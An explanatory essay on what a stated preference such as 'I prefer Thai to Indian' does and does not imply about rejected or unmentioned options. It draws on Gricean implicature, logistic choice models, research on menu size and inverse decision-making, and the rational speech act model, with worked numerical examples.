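# What a stated preference implies about the options not chosen

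## What "I prefer A to B" says, and what listeners add

A preference statement ranks at least one option above another, either directly, as in "I prefer tea to coffee," or by reporting a choice, as in "I took the train rather than the bus." People rely on such remarks when they buy presents, book restaurants or set up recommendation software. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied what a listener may conclude from them, because listeners usually conclude more than the words contain.

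Suppose Nadia is booking a team lunch and asks her colleague Tom, "Thai or Indian on Friday?" He answers, "I prefer Thai to Indian." She books the Thai restaurant, then tells another colleague that Tom can't stand Indian food. A month later, choosing between an Indian restaurant and a pizzeria, she books the pizzeria because of him. But Tom loves Indian food and cooks it most weekends, so he just wanted a change that Friday. His answer was true and Nadia heard it correctly, but she inferred a dislike he hadn't expressed.

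### The literal content

Tom's statement means that he ranks Thai food above Indian food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that a preference belongs to someone and compares one item with another, whereas "good" applies to an item by itself. So Tom hasn't said whether he likes Indian food. He could have said the same about two cuisines he loves or two he hates.

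Even the ranking can be unclear when A and B are kinds of thing. *Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2005) proposes a way to compute a ranking of, say, used cars from a buyer's remarks. "This car is better than that one" is easy to interpret, but "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" is harder because it mentions only one property and omits price, age and everything else. The buyer might mean that every compact is better than every SUV, or only that a compact is better than an SUV that is otherwise alike. Domshlak and Joachims doubt that anyone will settle which reading is right.

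Their own reading commits the buyer to as little as possible. They give a weight to each property and each combination of properties, then turn a remark into inequalities among only the weights it concerns. For example, a buyer might care more that a car is powerful or fast than that it has a clean accident record. A car can be powerful or fast by being both, only powerful, or only fast, so the remark becomes three inequalities. In each, the weights for that case must add up to more than the weight of a clean record. The remark implies nothing about the car's other properties. On this reading, a buyer who prefers compacts to SUVs can, without contradiction, want a particular SUV more than a particular compact, and Tom can prefer an excellent Indian restaurant to a mediocre Thai one.

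### Six things listeners add

Beyond the ranking, listeners tend to supply some or all of the following.

1. The menu, which is the set of options the speaker was choosing among. Nadia might imagine Tom surveying every restaurant in the neighbourhood, although she had offered him two.
2. A refusal of the unmentioned options, the ones the statement leaves out. If there is an Ethiopian place next door and Tom didn't name it, she might count that as a no.
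3. Dislike of the rejected option, the one the speaker considered and ranked lower.
4. A large gap between the two. Nadia might book a Thai restaurant forty minutes away, on the theory that Tom cares a good deal.
5. A position for the rejected option against some third option, as when she put Indian below pizza.
6. The feature that decided it, a feature being any property of an option that a preference may depend on. She might think Tom wants lighter food and start ordering salads.

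Each of these inferences is sometimes right, and a listener who never drew them would be hard to talk to. They also depend on one another. Tom can only have turned down the Ethiopian place if it was among his options. Nadia's mistake about pizza probably comes from a mistake about his reason, since someone who wants a change from his own curry this Friday may well want curry next month.

### Implicature

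The standard account of how people convey what they don't say comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. He calls what they convey this way an implicature, and listeners work it out by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the idea that talk is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose, and that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose requires. He breaks this expectation into maxims, two of which matter most for preferences. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the exchange requires. (He adds that one should be no more informative than that, but is unsure whether the addition is needed.) The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and Grice admits that this short wording hides questions he finds very hard.

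In his example of relevance, a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, so that is what he implicates. Tom's answer works the same way. Nadia asked about Friday and he replied with a general fact about his tastes, which bears on Friday only if he wants Thai food that day. She concluded that he did, and she was right.

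To illustrate the maxim of quantity, Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil well and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader can infer that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it.

What a listener can infer from a stated preference depends partly on the question it answers. Suppose Nadia had instead asked, "What do you think of Indian food?" and Tom had said, "I prefer Thai to Indian." She wanted his opinion of one cuisine and got a comparison, though he knows his own opinion and "I love it" would have been shorter. This gives her some reason to think he is lukewarm about Indian food, much as the reader of the reference has reason to think badly of the pupil. In the original exchange, the same answer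 gave her no such reason, because she had asked only for a comparison.

Nadia's reasoning also depends on what she thinks Tom would otherwise have said. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) makes the point with the sentence "The movie was good." On the view it sets out, a listener who finds "amazing" a likelier alternative than "funny" will more readily conclude that the movie was not amazing than that it was not funny. If Tom is a man who never says he loves anything, the absence of "I love it" means little. (The rational speech act model, a calculation in which the listener reasons about which of the available sentences the speaker would have picked in each possible situation, puts numbers on this.)

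According to Grice, a speaker may say less than the listener wants because he doesn't know more. Someone who is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France" implicates that he can't name the town. A remark also often has several possible explanations, and Grice holds that the speaker then implicates only that one or another of them is true. Tom's comparison might mean that he finds Indian food heavy, that he ate it yesterday, or that he dislikes it, so Nadia goes too far when she picks one.

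### The cancelling test

Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause that shows they aren't following the usual expectations, or by speaking in a setting that makes this obvious. Blome-Tillmann, in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, turns this into a test: speakers can deny what they merely implicated without contradicting themselves. For example, "There's a garage around the corner, but it's closed" is consistent, while "John is a bachelor, but he is married" is a contradiction.

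Tom can say "I prefer Thai to Indian, though I love both" without contradicting himself. This may surprise Nadia, but it shows that dislike of Indian food was never part of what he said. "I prefer Thai to Indian, but I don't rank Thai any higher" is a contradiction, because preferring Thai means ranking it higher. Tom can deny the other things listeners add as easily as he can deny dislike. He can say that it was a close call, that he'd have Indian over pizza any day, that he was only thinking of the two places Nadia named, that Ethiopian would have been better still, or that he has no idea why he feels this way.

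Passing the test shows only that a conclusion lies outside the literal content, not that the speaker conveyed it. "I prefer Thai to Indian, but I don't own a bicycle" is also free of contradiction, yet Tom's stated preference doesn't suggest that he owns a bicycle. Some implicatures also fail the test, though Blome-Tillmann regards these cases as rare and harmless. If Tom is asked whether there is any food he likes better than Indian and replies, "I prefer Thai to Indian," he implicates "yes". But "yes" also follows from his words, so he can't withdraw it.

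### What the speaker meant and what the listener worked out alone

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. Barb implicates that she isn't going, and Alan infers it. The distinction matters here because a listener can infer much that the speaker never implicated. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a survey chapter on Grice's ideas, explains the difference through intention: a speaker who means something intends the hearer to recognise that very intention. Tom meant Nadia to see that he wanted Thai food on Friday. Suppose she also guesses that he'd enjoy the new Vietnamese place, because most people she knows who like Thai food also like Vietnamese food. That could be an excellent guess, even though Tom didn't intend her to make it and may never have heard of the place.

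These inferences go wrong for different reasons. When the speaker intended the inference, the listener may have misunderstood him, or may have understood him correctly and been misled. If Barb does have to work but knows she is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him. The Vietnamese guess doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it fails if Nadia's acquaintances are a poor sample or if Tom is unusual.

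The ways to correct them also differ. If Tom says "I don't mean to imply anything about Vietnamese food", Nadia can keep her guess, because it was never based on what he meant. To change her mind, he would have to give her new evidence, such as that he hates fish sauce.

Many real inferences mix the two, because listeners work out what a speaker means partly from experience of how that speaker talks. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions. An adjective normally leads listeners to expect a contrast, so "the big cake" suggests a small cake nearby. Listeners made this inference with one speaker but showed no sign of it with another. According to the paper, people drop the inference when they don't believe the speaker chose the adjective for a reason. The paper also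 describes a 2016 experiment in which listeners heard two speakers, one of whom left out necessary adjectives. Listeners later attributed other under-informative instructions to her, so they had learned how informative she tended to be, beyond her use of particular words.

Both experiments concern objects on display, so they apply to preferences only by analogy, but the analogy is close. When Nadia asked "Thai or Indian?", she named both options herself, so Tom's mention of Indian food tells her very little about what was on his mind. If he had brought it up unprompted, she could reasonably have wondered why.

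### Ranking, liking and strength of preference

Two of the six additions, dislike and a large gap, are easy to confuse. Liking is how good a person finds an option by itself, as on a rating scale. Strength of preference is how much more a person likes one option than another. Here are three people who rated both cuisines from 0 to 10.

| | Thai | Indian | Ranking | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
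| Tom | 9 | 8 | Thai above Indian | 1 |
| Ana | 9 | 2 | Thai above Indian | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | Thai above Indian | 1 |

Ana, Tom and Ben can all truthfully say "I prefer Thai to Indian." Nadia wrongly assumed that Tom, like Ana, dislikes Indian food. Ben does dislike it as much as Ana, but he hardly cares which restaurant Nadia books because he would rather bring a sandwich. Tom's preference for Thai is only as strong as Ben's, but Tom will enjoy his lunch at either restaurant.

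Rankings don't give the size of the gap between options, so anyone who wants to turn them into numbers has to get it from somewhere else. Domshlak and Joachims look for the smallest set of weights that puts the preferred option at least 1 point ahead in every comparison the buyer has made. The 1 is a convenience of the method, not something the buyer said. People can state the strength of a preference directly, for instance by saying that they prefer Thai to Indian more than they prefer Indian to pizza. Domshlak and Joachims mention such statements but set them aside.

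### The logistic choice rule

Strength also affects what people do. Ana will pick Thai food practically every time. Tom, for whom the two are nearly level, will sometimes pick Indian because of the weather, or his mood, or what he had the night before. The usual way to express this is the logistic choice rule, a formula under which people choose a better option more often, and more reliably the larger its advantage. Economists know the version for two options as the binary logit and statisticians as the Bradley–Terry model:

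$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/s}}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the person picks A over B. The terms $u_A$ and $u_B$ are how much the person likes each option, so $u_A - u_B$ is the strength of preference. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and the noise parameter $s$ measures how much passing influences disturb the choice. When $s$ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the option they like more, and when $s$ is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss.

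If $s$ is 1 and A has an advantage of 1, the chance that the person picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. An advantage of 2 raises the chance to 88% and an advantage of 3 to 95%, while two equally good options get 50% each. If the ratings in the table are on the same scale as this noise, Tom picks Thai food 73% of the time and Ana 99.9%. The other 27% of the time, Tom picks Indian, and a colleague who inferred his ranking from one of those lunches would get it backwards.

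Ben's figure is also 73%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding six points to both of Ben's ratings wouldn't change his choices, and no number of lunches would reveal that he dislikes both cuisines. This matters for any system that uses the rule to learn a reward function (a numerical estimate of how good each outcome is to a person) from choices alone. Choices also only partly reveal how strong a preference is, because the formula divides strength by noise. Someone with an advantage of 2 and a noise of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does someone with an advantage of 1 and a noise of 0.5. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell a strong preference in an erratic person from a mild one in a steady person.

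## Working out which options the speaker was choosing among

The logistic choice rule compares the options someone was choosing among. If Tom has never noticed the Ethiopian place next door, his remark about Thai and Indian food is no evidence about whether he'd like it. So Nadia needs to know which options he was choosing among before she can infer anything else. An option may not have been among them because it wasn't available (the restaurant is closed on Fridays) or because it never crossed his mind, as when someone accepts a default without looking at the alternatives.

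When there are only a few options, a listener can usually assume that the speaker considered all of them. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) found that when people picked one of three snacks, all three affected the decision, though the researchers warn that this might not hold as the number of options grows. Someone ordering from a takeaway menu with ninety dishes has probably skipped whole pages.

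### What a choice implies at different menu sizes

Even when the speaker considered everything, the number of options affects what his choice implies. Suppose a person's likings run from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and that how much they like one option has no connection with how much they like another. Suppose also that they always pick the option they like most. On average, the likings for $n$ options split the scale into $n+1$ equal gaps, and the highest liking lies one gap below 10. That gives the chosen option. All $n$ likings add up to $5n$ on average, so subtracting the chosen one and sharing the rest among the $n-1$ others gives each rejected option:

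$$\text{chosen} = \frac{10n}{n+1} \qquad\qquad \text{each rejected} = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(5n - \frac{10n}{n+1}\right) = \frac{5n}{n+1}$$

| Options on the menu | Average liking for the chosen option | Average liking for each rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 8.57 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 4.55 |

If Nadia knows only that Tom prefers Thai food to Indian, she should estimate that he rates Thai 6.67 out of 10 and Indian 3.33. If he picked Thai from ten cuisines that included Indian, she should estimate 9.09 for Thai and 4.55 for Indian. That is only slightly below the 5 she would have guessed for Indian before he spoke, because a cuisine can be very good without being the best of ten.

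These figures depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real choices. If every restaurant in the neighbourhood is decent and Tom's liking for them ranges from 6 to 10, the averages for two options become 8.67 for the one he chooses and 7.33 for the other. If two of three options are branches of the same Indian chain, the figures for two options apply. If he picks at random half the time, his choice from ten options averages about 7 instead of 9.09.

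People miss the best option more often on some large menus. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026) measured how far each pick fell short of the best item on display, based on participants' earlier ratings. The shortfall grew with the number of items in a condition meant to be less demanding, and stayed fairly stable in the more demanding one. A long menu can also make people less happy with their choice. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (2024), a review of research on having too many options, satisfaction fell when researchers added attractive options and rose when they added unattractive ones.

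It also matters who chose the options. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Intentional Selection Assumption* that people offered a set of options may assume that someone picked them on purpose, and may draw conclusions from that. Nadia has more to go on because she picked the options herself. If she named Thai and Indian because she remembered Tom enjoying both, his likings for them probably start well above 5.

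The speaker may have cut the menu down himself. Suppose Tom thinks through ten cuisines and tells Nadia, "It's between Thai and Indian, and I prefer Thai." Under the original assumptions the best of ten averages 9.09 and the runner-up 8.18. If those two cuisines had been the only ones on offer, Indian would average 3.33. *Who Likes It More?*, a study of how people judge others from the set of options they would consider, found that people pick up on part of this. They think that someone with a shorter list likes each option on it more. (They also think that this person likes the whole category less.)

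### Reading a choice with the menu in view

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested how well people infer someone's preferences from a choice when they can see all the options. In their opening example, Alice chooses among three boxed lunches: an eggplant sandwich with a cookie, a turkey sandwich with cake, and a tuna sandwich with an apple. She takes the eggplant box. It is the only box with eggplant and the only one with a cookie, so she may love eggplant, or she may be putting up with it to get the cookie. If all three boxes had a cookie, the cookie couldn't explain her choice, and there would be stronger evidence that she likes eggplant.

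Jern and colleagues propose that an observer works backwards from the choice, which they call inverse decision-making. The observer supposes that Alice likes each feature by some amount and that her liking for a box is the sum of its features. The logistic choice rule, extended to several options, then gives the probability of her choice for any likings she might have:

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

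Here $U_j$ is her total liking for box $j$, and the sum on the bottom runs over every box on the menu. The observer then uses Bayes's rule to favour the likings under which her choice was probable:

$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(c)}$$

In this formula, $u$ is a possible set of likings, $c$ is the choice, and $P(u)$ is how plausible those likings were beforehand. $P(c)$ is the probability of the choice averaged over all the likings she might have. Almost anyone would take a bag of four sweets over a bag of one, so $P(c)$ is close to 1 for that choice and the observer learns almost nothing from it.

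In an example from the paper, a person has a 60% chance of valuing any given sweet at 1 and a 40% chance of valuing it at 2. The person picks sweet X over sweet A.

- The probability that they like X at 2 and A at 1 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and such a person picks X 73% of the time. The product is 0.175.
- The probability that they like both at 2 is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and such a person picks X half the time. The product is 0.08.
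- Before anyone knows their likings, they pick X half the time, so $P(c)$ is 0.5.

The chance that they like X at 2 is therefore (0.175 + 0.08) / 0.5, or 51%, up from 40%. If they picked X over both A and B, the same steps give 56%.

An older tradition in social psychology draws conclusions directly from visible features of a choice. One influential version, the correspondent inference theory of Jones and Davis, holds that a choice is most revealing when the chosen option has something the others lack. Jern and colleagues object that such theories lack a complete list of principles and a way to settle conflicts between them. To compare the approaches, they listed ten countable features of a choice, such as how many options the person passed up and whether X appeared in all of them, and used regression to find the feature weights that best matched participants' answers. They also tested two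 simplified versions of their own model, one using only the probability that a person who liked X best would make the choice, and the other using only how surprising the choice was.

In the first experiment, 85 undergraduates each received 47 cards. A card showed every option somebody had and which one they took, and that option always included X. For half the students the options were bags of sweets, and they put the cards in order of how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. For the others the options were sets of electric shocks, and they judged how well the person tolerated shock X. Four of the sweets cards differed only in the size of the menu:

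| Single sweets passed up for X | Average rank students gave the card (47 is the strongest evidence) | Average liking for X under the model (4.00 before the choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 4.88 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 42.3 | 5.16 |

The model's ranking of all the sweets cards had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The version that used only surprise scored 0.74. It went wrong on cards where X was in every bag, because picking one bag of four is surprising but has nothing to do with X. The version that looked only at people who liked X best scored −0.51. Someone who likes X best is more likely to pick it over one rival than over two, so this version treats a choice from a larger menu as weaker evidence.

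The ten features couldn't match the full model on the sweets, even though the researchers had fitted the features' weights to the students' answers and hadn't fitted the model at all. When they fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, the average correlation was 0.77, against 0.98 for the model. On the shocks, the model's correlation was 0.90, but two features were enough to beat it, and a single feature explained the answers of 21 of the 39 students analysed better than the model did. On cards held back for testing, the features' correlation fell to 0.69, though a variant designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.88. So the evidence for inverse decision-making is much stronger for pleasant options than for unpleasant ones.

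The second experiment took up a puzzle from a 1974 study by Newtson. Lee takes a bag containing X and A, passing up two bags of two other sweets each. Rachel takes a bag containing only X, passing up two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more. But he might have chosen the bag for A, so Rachel's choice seems a clearer sign of liking X. Newtson's principles conflict here, and he had no rule for weighing them. Under the model, Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of liking X, because even if Lee loves X, two good sweets in another bag could have tempted him away. The 160 online participants also leaned towards Rachel, and they leaned the way the model predicted in all eight comparisons they judged. The experiment was too small to check whether they leaned by the predicted amount.

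The third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If Rachel always takes what she likes most, seeing her make the same choice again gives no new information. The 30 participants thought it did, and in all eight comparisons their answers agreed with a model in which choices are somewhat noisy.

Some models that infer preferences from choices have trouble with duplicate options. If a commuter drives to work when a red bus is available, and still drives after an otherwise identical blue bus is added, these models infer that the commuter likes driving more than they did with one bus, although the second bus is not a meaningfully different option.

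Young children also consider the available options when they infer what someone likes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied a very similar model to an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman with three- and four-year-olds. Each child watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. Discs made up all of the toys in the box for some children, half for others (the other half were blue flowers), and 18% for the rest. The experimenter then offered the child a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time. On average, children picked the toy Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. Squirrel acted the same way in all three conditions, so the difference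 came from what he had passed up.

Guessing would score 0.67, and the model predicts no better than that when the box holds only one kind of toy. The children scored slightly higher, though the difference may be due to chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Squirrel could have taken nothing, so even the box of discs offered him a choice. Adding an unseen alternative to the model made it fit the children's answers more closely. The researchers predict that the difference should disappear if Squirrel clearly has to take something.

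Being able to walk away matters for adults too. Under the earlier assumptions, if someone has to eat at the only restaurant open, their liking for it will average 5. If they eat there but would have gone home rather than eat anywhere they liked less than 5, the average will be 7.5.

### What people do when nothing draws their attention to the menu

*Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six experiments with 10,092 American adults, all with plans registered in advance. In a recording from Chicago Booth, the business school where Hu works, she and a narrator describe the basic design. Participants read about ordering a side dish from a menu of two or six. Some chose a dish and rated how much they liked it. Others saw another person's choice and predicted how much that person would like it.

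Choosers liked their dish more when they picked from six options than when they picked from two, as the arithmetic suggests. Under the assumptions above, going from two options to six raises the average by 1.9 points, though this doesn't indicate the size of the effect in the experiments. Observers also knew the size of the menu, but it affected their predictions much less. An observer who predicts about the same liking for both menu sizes must be wrong about at least one of them.

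Hu and colleagues think that observers understand why menu size matters but don't attend to it. In support, they found three changes that reduced the error:

- Participants considered menus of several sizes together.
- The researchers described the decision as ranking the options, where before they had described it as choosing one.
- Participants had to recall the size of the menu before making their prediction.

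None of these changes teaches anyone how menus work, which is good evidence that attention was the problem. VanEpps makes the same point in Misbach's article *Choice Context Matters* (2026), using voting as an example. Someone who votes for one of two flawed candidates may only think the other is worse. Hu worries that observers who forget this will overestimate how far apart voters are.

In *An Asymmetry in the Perceived Informativeness of Self vs. Others’ Preference Expression*, Luo, Jung and Spiller (2024) ran four preregistered studies with 2,219 people and found that they often think other people's stated preferences reveal more than their own do. This related habit may add to the error. Nadia may take Tom's answer as a fact about him, although he knows it was about one Friday.

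Adults seem to handle menus almost perfectly in one set of experiments and barely notice them in the other. This is probably because Jern and colleagues gave their students 47 menus of different sizes to sort and, in their later experiments, showed two choices side by side. That is close to the first of the changes that reduced the error for Hu and colleagues. People can evidently take the menu into account when a comparison prompts them to, but often don't when they see only one choice.

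The children don't fit this explanation neatly, because each of them saw only one mixture of toys. But the box was right in front of them, Squirrel took five toys from it, and they were asked which toy he liked, whereas Hu's participants had to say how much. Any of these differences might explain the children's success.

A listener is usually worse off than the participants in either set of experiments, because a preference statement may not mention the options. Nadia knew on the day that she had offered Tom two cuisines. By the next month she remembered his answer but not her question. The recall prompt suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask oneself "out of what?" before predicting anything from a remembered preference. If Nadia can't remember, she can ask Tom.

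Researchers who study real purchases can't ask shoppers which options they were choosing among, so they have to reconstruct them. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) works out which wines each shopper had plausibly faced in the shop. The options matter because of the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, draws people towards A. Suppose a shop sells a good expensive beer and a poorer cheap one. If it adds a third beer that is no better than the good one and costs far more, more people will buy the good one. The ranking then depends on the options available, and someone who hears "I prefer the good beer" may not know that the third beer helped to produce the preference. Software that learns from purchase records can also get preferences wrong if it assumes the wrong set of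 options.

### Statements about kinds

Participants in these experiments judged choices between particular things, but people often state preferences between kinds, as in "I prefer compact cars to SUVs." Domshlak and Joachims observe that the proposals in philosophy and AI all treat such a statement as a comparison between fully described cars, but differ in which cars they compare.

Suppose a dealer has four cars: a cheap compact, an expensive compact, a cheap SUV and an expensive SUV. Two readings of the buyer's stated preference for compacts are already familiar. One is that every compact is better than every SUV, and the other is that a compact is better than an SUV that is otherwise alike ("other things equal"). The buyer might also mean that the best compact is better than the best SUV, which is natural if they want only one car, or that compacts are better on average.

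In the table, "yes" means that the reading alone ranks the compact higher. "If cheaper is better" means that the ranking follows if the listener also assumes that this buyer prefers the cheaper of two cars of the same size.

| Reading | Cheap compact over cheap SUV | Expensive compact over expensive SUV | Cheap compact over expensive SUV | Expensive compact over cheap SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every compact beats every SUV | yes | yes | yes | yes |
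| Other things equal | yes | yes | if cheaper is better | open |
| Best beats best | if cheaper is better | open | if cheaper is better | open |
| Better on average | open | open | if cheaper is better | open |

For example, if cheaper is better, the cheap compact beats the expensive SUV on both readings. On the "other things equal" reading, the cheap compact beats the cheap SUV, which beats the expensive SUV. On the average reading, if the cheap compact were no better than the expensive SUV, both compacts would be worse than the cheap SUV and neither would be better than the expensive one, so compacts couldn't be better on average.

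Only the strongest reading settles the last column, where the buyer has to trade size against price. A dealer who adopts it will show the buyer an expensive compact and never mention the cheap SUV, which the buyer might have preferred.

Domshlak and Joachims' own reading constrains only the weights for "compact" and "SUV," so it doesn't guarantee any of the four rankings. A separate weight for the combination "cheap SUV" could outweigh the difference between those two. But if the buyer has made only this one remark, their method uses the smallest weights that fit it, which are half a point for being a compact, minus half a point for being an SUV and zero for everything else. These weights put every compact above every SUV, at least until the buyer says more.

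"Other things equal" is a sensible reading to start from, because it covers the pairs a buyer is most likely to agree about. It works badly when features come bundled together. Suppose a buyer prefers compacts to SUVs only because SUVs cost more. At the same price this buyer would take the SUV, so the stated preference is false under this reading but may well be true of the average car on sale. Someone who needs seven seats and room for a wheelchair also has no pair of real cars to compare under this reading, because nobody makes a compact with both.

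"I prefer Thai to Indian" is also about kinds, and it leaves open whether Tom would still want Thai if the only Thai place were forty minutes away. The quickest way to settle such a question is to ask about a pair of options where the possible readings imply different choices. Nadia can ask Tom about the distant Thai place, and the car dealer can ask whether the buyer would take the expensive compact over the cheap SUV.

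## When silence about an option means it was turned down

Once a listener knows which options were available, she has to decide what to infer about the ones the speaker didn't name. Suppose Nadia points out a Thai restaurant and an Indian one and asks Tom, "Which of those do you like?" He says, "The Thai one." She'll probably conclude that he doesn't like the Indian one. This is the exhaustive reading of his answer, in which she assumes he named every option he likes.

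Her question affects what she can rule out. If she had asked "Which of those shall I book?", the same answer would suggest only that Tom doesn't want her to book the Indian restaurant this time. He could still love the food there.

### How the inference works

The reasoning rests on Grice's maxim of quantity, the expectation that people give as much information as the exchange requires.

1. Nadia asked about both restaurants.
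2. If Tom liked both, "both" would have been a true answer and a fuller one.
3. Tom knows whether he likes the Indian restaurant.
4. Saying "both" would have been easy, and he had no reason to think Nadia didn't want to hear it.
5. So if he liked both, he would have said so. He named only the Thai one, so he doesn't like the Indian one.

Silence about an option therefore implies that the speaker turned it down only if the question asked for a full list, the speaker knows about the option, and a fuller answer would have been easy and welcome. If Nadia had asked "Is there anywhere round here you like?", Tom could reasonably have named just one place. If he has never eaten at the Indian restaurant, he can only recommend the Thai one. If Nadia is on the phone and wants a name quickly, or has just been complaining about the Indian restaurant's owner, Tom may like both places and mention only one.

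When Nadia isn't sure about a condition, she can draw a weaker conclusion. For example, if she doesn't know whether Tom has tried the Indian restaurant, she can still conclude that he either doesn't like it or hasn't tried it.

### The rational speech act model, step by step

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, introduced the rational speech act model, which turns this reasoning into a calculation.

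Suppose Nadia knows that Tom likes at least one of the restaurants. She thinks he is equally likely to like only the Thai one, only the Indian one, or both. He can answer "Thai", "Indian" or "both".

She starts by striking out the situations in which an answer would be false:

| Answer | Likes only Thai | Likes only Indian | Likes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thai" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| "Indian" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
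| "both" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If she stopped here, "Thai" would leave a 50% chance that Tom likes both. But she can also consider what else he might have said. The model assumes that he gives only true answers and favours the ones that narrow things down most:

$$P(w \mid s) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w'} 1/|w'|}$$

Here $s$ is Tom's situation, $w$ is an answer that is true in it, and $|w|$ is the number of situations in which $w$ is true. The sum runs over every answer that is true in $s$. If Tom likes only the Thai restaurant, "Thai" is his only true answer, so he gives it every time. If he likes both, all three answers are true. "Thai" and "Indian" are each true in two situations, so each scores 1/2, while "both" is true in one and scores 1. The scores add up to 2, so he says "Thai" 25% of the time, "Indian" 25% and "both" 50%.

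Bayes's rule then combines these figures with how likely each situation was to begin with:

$$P(\text{likes both} \mid \text{"Thai"}) = \frac{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.25}{\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.25} = \frac{0.25}{1.25} = 20\%$$

Most of the fall from 50% to 20% would happen even if Tom didn't choose his words well. If he picked at random among his true answers, he would say "Thai" a third of the time when he liked both, and the chance that he likes both would fall to 25%. Hearing "Thai" lowers that chance mainly because someone who likes both has other true answers to give.

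For the same reason, Nadia still learns something from a question that allows only one name. Suppose she asks Tom to name one restaurant he likes. If he likes both, he says "Thai" half the time, so once he says "Thai", the chance that he likes both is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%.

Now suppose Tom enjoys most food, so Nadia starts with a 60% chance that he likes both and 20% for each of the other situations. Tom's behaviour in each situation is the same as before, so only the last step changes:

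$$P(\text{likes both} \mid \text{"Thai"}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} = 43\%$$

| How Nadia reasons from "Thai" | Chance he likes both, if all three situations were equally likely | Chance he likes both, if she started at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes out false situations only | 50% | 75% |
| Considers what he might have said, one name allowed | 33% | 60% |
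| Considers what he might have said, "both" allowed | 20% | 43% |

So a listener who knows that Tom is easy to please should infer less from his silence, though still something.

### What the question asked for

What people infer from a reply can depend on the question it answers. The word "some", for example, literally means "at least one" but often suggests "not all". Someone who asks "Did all the students pass?" and hears "Some did" will conclude that some failed. If the question was "Did any students pass?", the same reply leaves open whether they all did. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) attributes the explanation to the linguist Craige Roberts, who argues that a reply takes its meaning partly from the question people are trying to settle.

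A narrow question can even reverse the inference. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) gives the example of a couple, Mary and Peter, who usually go out together. Someone who asks "Did Mary come to the party?" and hears that she did can reasonably conclude that Peter probably came too. If the question was which of Peter, Mary, Fred and Sue came, "Mary did" suggests that Peter stayed at home. Similarly, if Nadia asks only whether Tom likes the Thai restaurant, his "yes" might make her more confident that he'd like the Vietnamese one.

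When there is no explicit question, the listener has to guess what the speaker was trying to settle. Van Tiel and colleagues (2016) showed how much the inference then depends on the words. They gave people short remarks, each containing a word with a stronger alternative, and asked whether the speaker meant to deny the stronger one, such as whether someone who calls a student intelligent means that the student isn't brilliant. Across 43 pairs of words, the share of people who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100%, and Ronai and Xiang (2022) report that seven pairs were at 4% and two at 100%. Almost 90% took "some" to mean "not all", but fewer than 40% took "good" to mean "not excellent".

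Van Tiel and colleagues tested only 25 people in one experiment and 29 in another, according to Linglib, an online library of findings in linguistics. But the two experiments agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), and the pattern has held up since. *Quantifying scalar diversity* (Ronai and Xiang, 2021) describes a replication with 80 American English speakers and 60 pairs of words, in which some participants read the plain remark and others read it with "only" added ("The student is only intelligent"). In a paper on the replication and its follow-ups, Ronai and Xiang found that when a supportive context and "only" were both present, the differences between pairs disappeared and almost everyone drew the inference.

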